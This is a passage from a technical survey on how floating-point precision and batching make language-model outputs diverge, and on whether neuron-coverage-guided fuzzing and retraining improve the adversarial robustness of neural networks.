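Despite its extra precision, FP16 sometimes gave a larger spread in accuracy than BF16. That makes sense if precision mainly affects whether and when two texts diverge, since the size of the original rounding error no longer matters after that. On MATH500, over 90% of one model's answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

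### The condition for a flipped token

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and changed only the number format. Repeating a run in BF16 gave exactly the same text each time. But when they ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on school maths problems in BF16 and then in FP16, only 41% of the texts matched. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts diverged. (The highest rates came from models whose activations became unstable in FP16, sometimes producing NaN, so they don't measure ordinary rounding alone.)

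Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the logits in the two formats, $\Delta z = \hat z - z$ the shifts between them, and $a$ the top token under $z$. If each set of logits has a single largest value, the top token changes exactly when some other token $b$ satisfies

$$\Delta z_b - \Delta z_a > z_a - z_b$$

The token changes when $\hat z_b > \hat z_a$, which happens when the second logit gains more on the first than the original gap between them. Suppose the top two logits are 10 and 9.98. If the first falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.02, the second gains 0.03, which is more than the gap of 0.02, so the token changes. If both rise by 5, the token stays the same. The half-margin rule follows from this inequality.

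The condition is exact, but nobody can check it until both runs have computed their logits, and by then any flip is already visible. Du and colleagues tested a simpler rule that uses only the top two tokens and predicts a flip when their shifts differ by more than the smaller of the two runs' margins. It classified 88% of steps correctly for TinyLlama and 89% for Qwen2.5-3B, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 63% and 55%. A cruder rule, based on the average size of the shifts across the whole vocabulary, scored 86% and 83%, so measuring the top two tokens' shifts improved accuracy only slightly.

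They also compared the steps where TinyLlama's texts diverged with matched steps from prompts where they didn't:

| Average at the measured step | Texts diverged | Texts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error in the last hidden layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Size of the error in the logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Margin between the top two tokens | 0.039 | 5.73 |

Margins at flips are small partly because the half-margin rule requires it. Errors could also have been larger where the texts diverged, but they were slightly smaller. A separate measurement of how much the error changed the gap between the top two tokens also found no difference between the groups. Which prompts diverge therefore depends on where the near ties are.

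For 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the top two logits were exactly equal at the step where the texts first differed. The condition above doesn't cover exact ties, where the software's tie-breaking rule picks the token. Ties are common because 16-bit logits are coarse. BF16, for example, has only 128 values from 16 up to 32.

Du and colleagues found that longer texts diverged about as often as shorter ones. On harder problems, where the texts were about three times as long, two models' outputs agreed for 44% and 30% of prompts, compared with 41% and 31% on the school problems. If one token in 1,000 flipped, independently of the rest, length would matter much more, because a 100-token text would have a 10% chance of diverging and a 5,000-token text a 99% chance. Near ties are evidently not spread evenly. Half of the diverging texts had usually separated within the first 50 tokens.

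### Where 16-bit storage loses accuracy

Software for language models divides the work into kernels, which are GPU programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* traces the errors to the boundaries between kernels. Its researchers examined the machine instructions and found that most kernels take 16-bit inputs but do their arithmetic in FP32. Each kernel then rounds its results to 16 bits so that it can store them for the next one. If $F$ is the exact step, $F_p$ the kernel's arithmetic and $Q$ the rounding for storage, the total error has two parts:

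$$Q(F_p(x)) - F(x) = \underbrace{Q(F_p(x)) - F_p(x)}_{\text{storage}} + \underbrace{F_p(x) - F(x)}_{\text{arithmetic}}$$

For almost every kernel, the storage part was much larger. The exception was attention, which also rounds some intermediate results inside the kernel. To test the explanation, the researchers did all the arithmetic in FP32 and cut the stored results to a chosen number of bits. The model's answers to medical exam questions changed less often as they kept more bits, and were nearly stable well before the full precision of FP32.

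Rounding FP32 totals to 16 bits for storage can magnify a difference between two machines but can't create one, because identical totals round to the same 16-bit number. The first difference has to come from something else, such as the order of addition. Suppose two orders give totals of 1.00390613 and 1.00390637. The nearest BF16 numbers are 1 and 1.0078125, and their midpoint, 1.00390625, lies between the two totals. One machine therefore stores 1 and the other stores 1.0078125, which makes the difference about 33,000 times larger. If both totals had fallen on the same side of the midpoint, rounding would have removed the difference.

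Any one pair of totals is unlikely to fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint. But each layer has thousands of activations, so some stored value soon differs, and every later step starts from slightly different numbers.

The researchers then ran five models on 4,500 questions from medicine, law and finance, and compared each final answer with that of an FP32 run on an H100 GPU. Depending on the model, 8.0% to 16.5% of answers changed in BF16, 3.8% to 6.0% in FP16, and at most 0.01% in FP32, averaged over three kinds of GPU. Many of the changed answers they read from a smaller medical test, especially at higher precision, came from questions on which the model had gone back and forth between options.

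### How far the word "chaos" applies

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describe this behaviour as chaotic. They took a prompt's embeddings $x$, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and moved them a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$. They then measured how far the network's last hidden vector $f$ moved in proportion:

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x)\|_2}{\epsilon}$$

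In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B they found three regimes, depending on the size of $\epsilon$:

- In the constant regime, the change is too small to survive rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, some of the change survives, and rounding largely determines how far the output moves. The direction of the change hardly matters.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the network's real sensitivity outweighs the rounding. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the directions to which the exact function is most sensitive did produce the largest changes.

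Using more bits moves the regimes to smaller values of $\epsilon$ but doesn't remove them.

Over a series of tiny steps in FP32, the average slope of the output between consecutive steps ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million, depending on the model and the prompts. The median slope was zero because most steps changed nothing, while a few made the output jump. Rounding to the nearest whole number has the same effect. Going from 0.4999999 to 0.5000001 changes the result from 0 to 1, a slope of 5 million, but the slope is zero almost everywhere else. Halving the step doubles the slope at the jump without making the jump any bigger. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a rare jump by a tiny step gives a huge slope even when the output has barely moved.

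And it had barely moved. The largest drift they report was between 0.0001 and 0.015. The average margin between the top two tokens was 0.5 or more in every setting, and in three of the four settings its minimum equalled its average to four decimal places. None of this comes close to changing a token. (The figures for GPT-OSS-20B rest on only ten prompts from each of two datasets.)

Their maps of the top token look much more dramatic, with black and white points scattered like static. They started from a point where the top two logits were almost equal and moved the embeddings by at most $10^{-8}$ along each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points gave different tokens, and each map had 779 to 866 separate regions. This scatter is expected wherever rounding errors are larger than the gap between the top two logits. The maps don't describe prompts whose top token has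 a clear lead.

Another of their experiments suggests that the underlying network is fairly orderly. In one direction, a single measurement gave a slope above 900, although the exact function's slope is about 615. When they averaged 100 runs with a little random noise added to the input, the estimate settled near 600. They also say that unstable arithmetic explains failure rates of 23–31% in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test any such system.

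In mathematics, chaos usually means that nearby starting points separate exponentially as a process repeats. Text generation is closer to this than a single pass through the network is, because the model feeds its own output back in and one flipped token can change everything after it. However, different texts often lead to the same result. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs at BF16 and FP16 precision, only 26% of the pairs of texts were identical, but 97.6% of the pairs had the same test result.

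### The cost of higher precision

Larger rounding errors can flip larger margins, so one remedy is to make the errors smaller. Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates flips but needs twice as much memory for weights as BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory needed with LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of answers diverged.

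Estimates of how much FP32 slows inference vary widely. Yuan and colleagues say that it doubles the running time, Du and colleagues measured a 38% increase, and *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* reports slowdowns of 4 to 13 times. The workload probably explains much of the gap. Du and colleagues generated one text at a time, so the GPU spent most of its time fetching weights from memory. On a busy server, the speed of the arithmetic matters more, and an H100 multiplies matrices about 15 times faster in BF16 than in FP32.

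HEAL, the method proposed in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, gets extra precision out of the fast 16-bit hardware. It splits each activation $h$ into two FP16 numbers,

$$h \approx h_{\text{hi}} + \frac{h_{\text{lo}}}{2^{10}}$$

and multiplies each by the weights separately. For example, FP16 rounds 1.0003 to 1. HEAL stores the 1 and also the remainder of 0.0003, scaled up to about 0.307 so that it keeps its digits. For attention, it stores values as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, because floating-point formats waste bits on a range that these values don't use. A lighter version leaves out the split for ordinary matrix multiplications. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

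| Method | Answers that differ from the FP32 reference | Time per token, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | 1 |
| HEAL, lighter version | 0.92% | 1.2–1.4 |
| HEAL | 0.07% | 2.1–2.2 |
| FP32 with LayerCast | 0.01% | 4.4–13.1 |

Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation. It recomputes only the final layer in FP32, and only when the margin is below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. The repair raised agreement between TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 texts from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. When the top logits are above 2, different 16-bit values are more than 0.001 apart, so in practice the repair acts mostly on exact ties.

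Recomputing the final layer in FP32 at every step gave 60% agreement between the two runs, but also recomputing the normalisation step before that layer lowered agreement to 44%. Du and colleagues explain that the extra recomputation changes tokens on which the two runs would have agreed. Recomputing in FP32 also stopped helping when the GPU processed eight prompts at once.

### Batch-invariant kernels

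Another approach makes rounding errors the same every time without reducing them. The errors can vary because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and a kernel may divide a long sum differently depending on the batch's size. The rounding in one user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in the batch as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Each kernel gives the same result when it runs again on the same batch. According to the post, as quoted by Willison (2025), a typical pass through a language model contains no additions whose order depends on when GPU threads finish. Many engineers had blamed such additions, which do affect the graph networks of the previous section.

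Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes the main experiment, in which Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical up to the 103rd token, where 992 continued one way and 8 another. With batch-invariant kernels, which split up every sum in the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Keeping sums split at the same points takes care throughout the software. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) gives an example from SGLang, a program for running language models. Suppose two users each send 6,000 tokens, SGLang reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, and its attention kernel adds up results in pieces of 2,048 tokens. After the first user's text, there is room for 2,192 tokens of the second user's text, which is one full piece and 144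 tokens of the next. The second user's sums would then be split at a point that depends on the length of the first user's text. The deterministic version avoids this by leaving the incomplete piece for the next round.

LMSYS ran several tests of SGLang with 50 trials each. The ordinary version produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic version always produced one. The deterministic version also works when the model samples tokens at random. It adds noise calculated from a user-supplied seed to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text.

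Deterministic inference is slower. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reproduces Thinking Machines' timings: 26 seconds for the ordinary software, 55 for the first deterministic version, and 42 with a better attention kernel, still 62% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for its two faster attention kernels, though on a different workload, and recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments. At the time, that mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another widely used program, now lists several such models as validated.

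### Repeatable answers and test scores

A deterministic program lets developers replay a conversation or reproduce a failure that a fuzzer has saved, but it doesn't widen the gap in probability between competing words. If "have" leads "know" by 0.01 percentage points, the program will choose "have" every time, and a small change to the prompt or a software update could still reverse the choice. TinyLlama gave the same text on every run within each format, but for most prompts the text differed between the two formats. Batch-invariant kernels also don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of GPU.

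Running a benchmark once in FP32 gives a score that others can reproduce, but the score is still based on one answer per question, and some of those answers depended on near ties. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points per run, as in the worst case above, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a ten-point lead for one model over another on AIME could easily be noise. On MATH500, the standard deviation per run was at most 1.6 points, so a ten-point lead there would be much less likely to be noise.

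Yuan and colleagues also reduced the variation between configurations in BF16 by letting the models sample tokens at random and averaging the scores over repeated runs. For the model with the 9.15-point spread, the standard deviation between configurations fell to 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. FP32 was no longer clearly better, at 1.2 and 0.7 points, because with only 30 problems the randomness of sampling also affects the scores. They recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars, or using FP32 if there is time for only one greedy run.

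Individual answers can also change while the total score stays nearly the same. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 100 school maths problems in both formats, and it solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. But it solved 9 of the problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. If each of those 19 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the totals would typically have differed by about four. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems when prompted in its usual chat format, only 2% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

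## Neuron coverage, retraining and robustness

Coverage-guided fuzzers favour inputs that cause new internal behaviour, on the premise that these inputs lead the search to failures. Many of their designers also hope that retraining a network on those failures will make it robust. Since 2019, researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on image classifiers, with poor results for adversarial examples.

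### What the criteria count

Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with the test generator DeepXplore. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. A neuron is covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold $t$. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write the coverage of a test set $T$ as

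$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{|\{n : f(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $f(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$ and $|N|$ is the number of neurons.

It can take very few tests to reach 100%. Suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, -x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_4 = \max(0, -x_2)$$

With $t = 0$, the input (1, 1) covers $h_1$ and $h_3$, and (−1, −1) covers the other two. After these two tests, no further test can raise the coverage.

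Now suppose the network adds up the four values, which gives $|x_1| + |x_2|$, and answers A if the sum is above 1.9 and B otherwise. Lowering both inputs of (1, 1) by 0.05 changes the answer. If the cut-off were 0.5 instead, both inputs would have to be lowered by 0.75. The two networks have the same hidden neurons, so any set of tests has the same coverage on both, although the first network is 15 times as sensitive at this point.

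Neuron coverage saturates in larger networks too. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 ordinary texts through BERT, a language model from 2018. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5.

Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria in DeepGauge (2018). They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides this range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. In the example, the output of each of the four neurons ranges from 0 to 1, and $k = 10$ gives 40 sections in total. The two tests reach only the top and bottom sections of each neuron, which makes 8 of the 40, or 20%. Eighteen well-chosen tests would reach all 40.

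Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the training range. If the tests push $U$ neurons above their highest training value and $L$ neurons below their lowest, then

$$\text{NBC} = \frac{U + L}{2|N|}$$

Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper side, $U/|N|$. A ReLU neuron whose lowest training value was 0 can never go below that value, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in a network made up of such neurons.

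Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang proposed a layer-wise criterion, NLC, in 2023. Instead of checking neurons one at a time, it measures how widely the tests spread the activations of a whole layer. For every pair of neurons in a layer, it takes the covariance, which measures how much the two outputs vary together, and adds up the absolute values:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i, j} |\text{cov}(h_i, h_j)|$$

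For the two tests in the example, all 16 covariances are 0.25 or −0.25, so the score is 4. Adding the input (0, 0) as a third test lowers the score to about 2.67, because this input lies between the other two. Adding a test can therefore lower coverage. When Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to ordinary ones, the NLC score fell for every model and every attack. A variant called NLC+ skips inputs that would lower the spread, but its score depends on the order of the tests.

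### The argument for coverage

In conventional software, a bug in a line of code stays hidden until a test runs that line. Supporters of neuron coverage argue that tests which leave neurons unused similarly leave some of the network's behaviour unexamined.

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) describes a fuzzer built on this reasoning. An image-generating network makes slightly altered copies of a photograph. The fuzzer keeps a copy only if a second network, VGG-19, extracts similar features from the copy and the original (cosine similarity above 0.9). Copies that raise neuron coverage go back into the pool for further mutation. Retraining on the fuzzer's images raised one classifier's accuracy from 86.72% to 97.25%.

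That is a big improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy. Comparing one network before and after retraining also can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of more training images.

Supporters also pointed out that adversarial examples raise coverage. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) recount in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* that Ma and colleagues reported that their criteria scaled to networks of practical size and could detect the errors that attacks cause. If failures cause unusual activations, searching for such activations seems a reasonable way to find failures. However, harmless new inputs can also cause them, so adversarial examples should be compared with inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

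### One hundred image classifiers

The largest early test came from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on each method's images, giving 100 networks in total. They then calculated 25 metrics, including eight coverage criteria, and looked for correlations among them.

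They compared metrics using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. They measured robustness with a bound on the Lipschitz constant and with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must move before the network's answer can change.

Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness scores and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz bound. A correlation of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 64% of pairs of networks. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

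This comparison used the same test images for every network trained on a dataset, so it tests whether networks in which those images activate many neurons are more robust. To justify using neuron coverage to guide a fuzzer, a study would have to show that tests with higher coverage expose more failures in the same network.

Dong and colleagues tested more directly whether retraining to increase coverage improves robustness. They compared how much the attacked images increased a test set's coverage with how much the robustness scores changed after retraining. The two changes were not positively correlated for any coverage criterion. For one criterion, based on the most active neurons in each layer, the increase in coverage was negatively correlated with the change in CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10.

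The robustness scores are weak measurements, so a real correlation could have been missed. The Lipschitz bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' constants, and CLEVER is a statistical estimate that doesn't check whether an attack succeeds. Some results also differed between types of network, and those for the GoogLeNet family were often the opposite of the others.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), by Zenan Li and colleagues, gave a reason to expect little correlation. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into regions and count how many the tests reach. As Dong and colleagues report, adversarial examples are spread throughout these regions, so an ordinary image can cover a region without revealing the adversarial examples in it. Natural mistakes, by contrast, are rare, so most regions contain none, and reaching a new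 region usually produces another correct answer. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Li's team also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its natural images that the network misclassified.

### Adding coverage to a search

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that favoured higher neuron coverage to PGD, an attack that already works well. Yang and colleagues report that this made PGD worse at finding adversarial examples. One would expect this if raising coverage competes with changing the label, because activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the margin, which must reach zero before the label can change.

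Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Shenao Yan and colleagues. They compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with PGD and the one-step gradient attack on four image datasets, including one of larger satellite photographs. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the gradient attacks' images than of DeepHunter's ($p < 0.001$).

Unlike the gradient attacks, DeepHunter also rotates and blurs images, so Yang and colleagues tested whether these mutations made it less effective. They compared a version that could only change pixel values directly with one that could only use transformations such as rotation and blurring, and found no significant difference in failure rates ($p = 0.45$).

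This is good evidence that gradient-based search finds more adversarial failures than DeepHunter does. It is weaker evidence against coverage itself, because DeepHunter chooses its mutations at random, while PGD uses gradients to calculate the most harmful direction. Isolating the effect of coverage would require comparing DeepHunter with a version that mutates images the same way but ignores coverage.

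All of these experiments tested for wrong labels. Boundary coverage, like TensorFuzz's rule, may be more useful for finding numerical failures, because pushing neurons far above the range they reached in training can bring the calculation closer to overflow.

### Coverage on language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, all of which were several years old by 2026. They treated the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as neurons and averaged them over all the tokens in a text.

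They first asked whether coverage reveals errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either 5,000 altered texts that it got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed its answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not.

Adversarial texts raised coverage by an average of only 0.32 percentage points more than harmless ones. In the decoder-only models, for example, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with adversarial texts and by 21.6 points with harmless ones. Several of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to judge from it whether a new text is adversarial.

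Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects the variety of a test set. They compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. If it does, the varied set should have the highest coverage, followed by a large set of altered texts and then a smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most exceptions involved NLC, NLC+ or plain neuron coverage with a low threshold.

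The third question concerned how evenly a test set represents the categories, which they call sample fairness. Coverage ranked the test sets as expected in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT at a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 67.5% with 5,000 texts from one category and 83.0% with the same number from two. A tester who already has labels can count the categories, so coverage is more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label.

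Finally, they used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Each method started with 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words:

| Method | Mutants that changed the answer | Increase over random mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 1% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 14% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 13% |
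| All three criteria | 2,045 | 29% |

Plain neuron coverage found 15 more failures than random mutation, a difference that chance could easily produce. The combined search found 456 more, which is a real improvement for a fuzzer. But each method was given the same number of mutants regardless of how long it took. Measuring all three criteria took about 265 seconds, during which random mutation could have tried more texts.

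Coverage may not be the reason for the improvement, either. As Ren and colleagues describe it, random mutation altered only the original texts, while the guided search also altered mutants that had increased coverage. The guided search could therefore make more changes to a text, and more changes make a different answer more likely. The results fit this explanation, since plain neuron coverage saturates early and so would return few mutants to the queue for further changes. A fairer comparison would have the random search return the same number of mutants to its queue, chosen without regard to coverage.

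### Adversarial training as the comparison

Retraining on a fuzzer's failures adds the failing inputs to the training set, with their correct labels, and trains the network again. The natural comparison is adversarial training, which also trains on altered inputs but uses an attack to create them. It tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\ x + \delta,\ y)\right]$$

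where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to the input can cause, and training adjusts the weights to lower its average. Since nobody can usually calculate this maximum exactly, training approximates it with an attack such as PGD and attacks the network again as its weights change.

After a network is retrained on a fixed list of failures, its weights have changed, and an attacker can look for other failures that were not on the list. The list is also often short. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites a CIFAR-10 experiment in which the fuzzer generated 4,023 tests, compared with 50,000 ordinary training images. Researchers often limit the number of adversarial examples on purpose, because training on more of them lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

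Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. When Wang and colleagues attacked half the images in each training batch, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 84.3%, and when they attacked all of them, it fell to 81.6%.

### Retraining with and without coverage

If coverage identifies especially useful failures, networks should benefit more from retraining on failures that raise it. Yang and colleagues retrained networks on misclassified images that increased coverage, and separately on misclassified images that did not. They compared the results on eleven measures, such as the misclassification rate and the network's confidence in its wrong answers. None of the differences was significant ($p$-values from 0.079 to 0.487). The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no reason to measure coverage when choosing failures for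 retraining.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a similar comparison with YOLOv3, a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They altered images either with ordinary changes, such as brightness, flipping and cropping, or with an attack designed for object detectors. An image counted as a failure if the alteration reduced the detector's score far enough. For some of the retrained networks, the image also had to increase coverage. The score was mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects and avoids false alarms. The table gives its average relative improvement after retraining:

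| Retrained on | Coverage required | Unaltered photographs | Adversarial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | Yes | 26.3% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary changes | No | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Attacked images | Yes | 26.4% | 63.5% |
| Attacked images | No | 27.2% | 67.2% |

Requiring higher coverage brought no clear benefit. Results were slightly better without it, but each of those rows averages only two networks, which is too few to show that coverage does harm. For ordinary changes, those two networks improved by 58% and 69% on the adversarial photographs.

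Here, retraining on images with ordinary changes also helped against an attack. But some of the improvement probably came from additional data, since the altered images were made from 5,000 photographs that the original detector was not trained on. The improvement on unaltered photographs also suggests that the additional data helped.

### Fuzzers that follow the loss

More recent fuzzers designed for retraining have moved away from coverage. Sensei (Gao et al., 2020) uses genetic programming to generate images for testing and retraining. RobOT (2021) alters images by following the gradient, much as PGD does, and uses a loss-based score to decide when to stop and which failures to keep. Its experiments measured how much retraining improved robustness to PGD and the one-step gradient attack.

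Wang and colleagues' fuzzer, Clover, prioritizes failures surrounded by similar failures. It makes small random changes to a misclassified image and averages the probabilities that the network then gives to the same wrong label. If the probabilities for three altered copies are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the average is 0.57. Clover would select a misclassified image with an average of 0.82 over this one, because the network's mistake extends more consistently around that image.

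Clover creates new failures by taking a change that worked on one image and applying it to another image of the same class for which it has found the same wrong label. It then follows the gradient to increase the network's confidence in the wrong label. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and retrained each network for up to 40 passes through the data.

On 20,000 images made with the same two attacks, Clover's gain in accuracy was 48–100% larger than RobOT's and 67–129% larger than that of ADAPT, a coverage-based fuzzer. When Clover only selected from an existing pool of failures, its gain was 11–18% larger than with random selection. This suggests that its selection rule helps, but that much of the benefit comes from retraining on adversarial examples of any kind.

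The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the 20,000 images were fixed attacks on the original network. The retrained network could classify them correctly and still be easy to fool with new attacks. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with two halves of MNIST, one network correctly classified 57% of the adversarial images made for the other, without any defence, because it was a different network. Retraining starts from the old weights, so old attacks should transfer better than they did between those two networks, but the same effect could still inflate the gain. Measuring robust accuracy requires new attacks on the retrained network.

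Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training could entirely replace fuzzing and retraining. However, their main comparison of gains covers fuzzers and ways of selecting tests, so it doesn't show whether Clover makes a network more robust than adversarial training would for the same computing time.

### Fixing one kind of failure

A network can become completely resistant to a fuzzer's mutations and easier to attack in other ways. Suppose an image has two pixels and the network answers A when this score is positive:

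$$s = 10x_1 - 5x_2 - 2.5$$

For the image (0.6, 0.5), the score is 1. A fuzzer that only changes brightness equally across the image can bring the score to zero by darkening both pixels by 0.2. An attacker who lowers the first pixel and raises the second needs to change each by only 0.067.

Now suppose retraining on the darkened images changes the score to

$$s = 10x_1 - 10x_2$$

The original image still scores 1, and changing its brightness has no effect, so the fuzzer would find no failures however long it ran. But the attacker now needs to change each pixel by only 0.05, so the network has become more sensitive.

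Yang and colleagues found a comparable mismatch in trained networks. Adversarial training with gradient attacks lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images ($p = 0.024$), and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures that gradient attacks found. They had suspected that DeepHunter's rotations and blurs caused the mismatch, but it remained when they restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values directly. Two searches can therefore expose different weaknesses even when both alter pixel values.

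The number of failures that testing finds in an adversarially trained network also depends heavily on the fuzzer. Wang and colleagues ran Clover and RobOT on four such networks. Clover generated 9.2 times as many failing images as RobOT, compared with 3.6 times as many on ordinary networks. A tester who used only RobOT could easily have overestimated how robust the adversarially trained networks were.

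## Random testing and worst-case robustness

When a fuzzer finds no failures, a tester may draw two separate conclusions. The first is that random perturbations rarely change the network's answer, and the second is that no permitted perturbation of an ordinary input changes it.

For an input $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$, define a score for every altered input $x'$:

$$s(x') = \max_{i \ne c} z_i(x') - z_c(x')$$

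The score is negative while $c$ has the largest logit. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure robustness by the failure rate

$$\mu = P\left(s(x + \delta) \ge 0\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation from a distribution that the tester specifies. Worst-case robustness instead requires $s(x + \delta) < 0$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. A network that meets this requirement has a failure rate of zero for perturbations within the ball. But a failure rate of zero doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness, because a single failing point has probability zero under continuous noise.

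### No failures in N tests

If each random perturbation independently causes a failure with probability $\mu$, the chance that $N$ tests all pass is $(1 - \mu)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1 - \mu)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If n independent random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. That bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 tests and 3 in a million after a million tests. Testing can easily miss rarer failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

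The bound applies to the average over everything the tester sampled. If a network passes tests on 1,000 random perturbations of each of 500 images, its average failure rate is below about 6 in a million, but its failure rate on any one image could still be 3 in 1,000.

Random test results also apply only to the distribution the tester used. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier they had trained on noisy photographs. They compared images with severe Gaussian noise added in memory to a published set with the same kind of noise, saved as compressed files. People can hardly see the difference, but the classifier was 57% accurate on the first set and only 10% accurate on the second.

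### Why a fuzzer's tests don't earn the bound

The calculation multiplies $N$ equal probabilities, so it is valid only if the tests are independent and drawn from one fixed distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer meets neither condition, because each mutant resembles its parent and the results so far determine which inputs the fuzzer mutates next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a research roadmap, compares this adaptive bias to a problem in ecology, where researchers also adapt their sampling to discover species faster.

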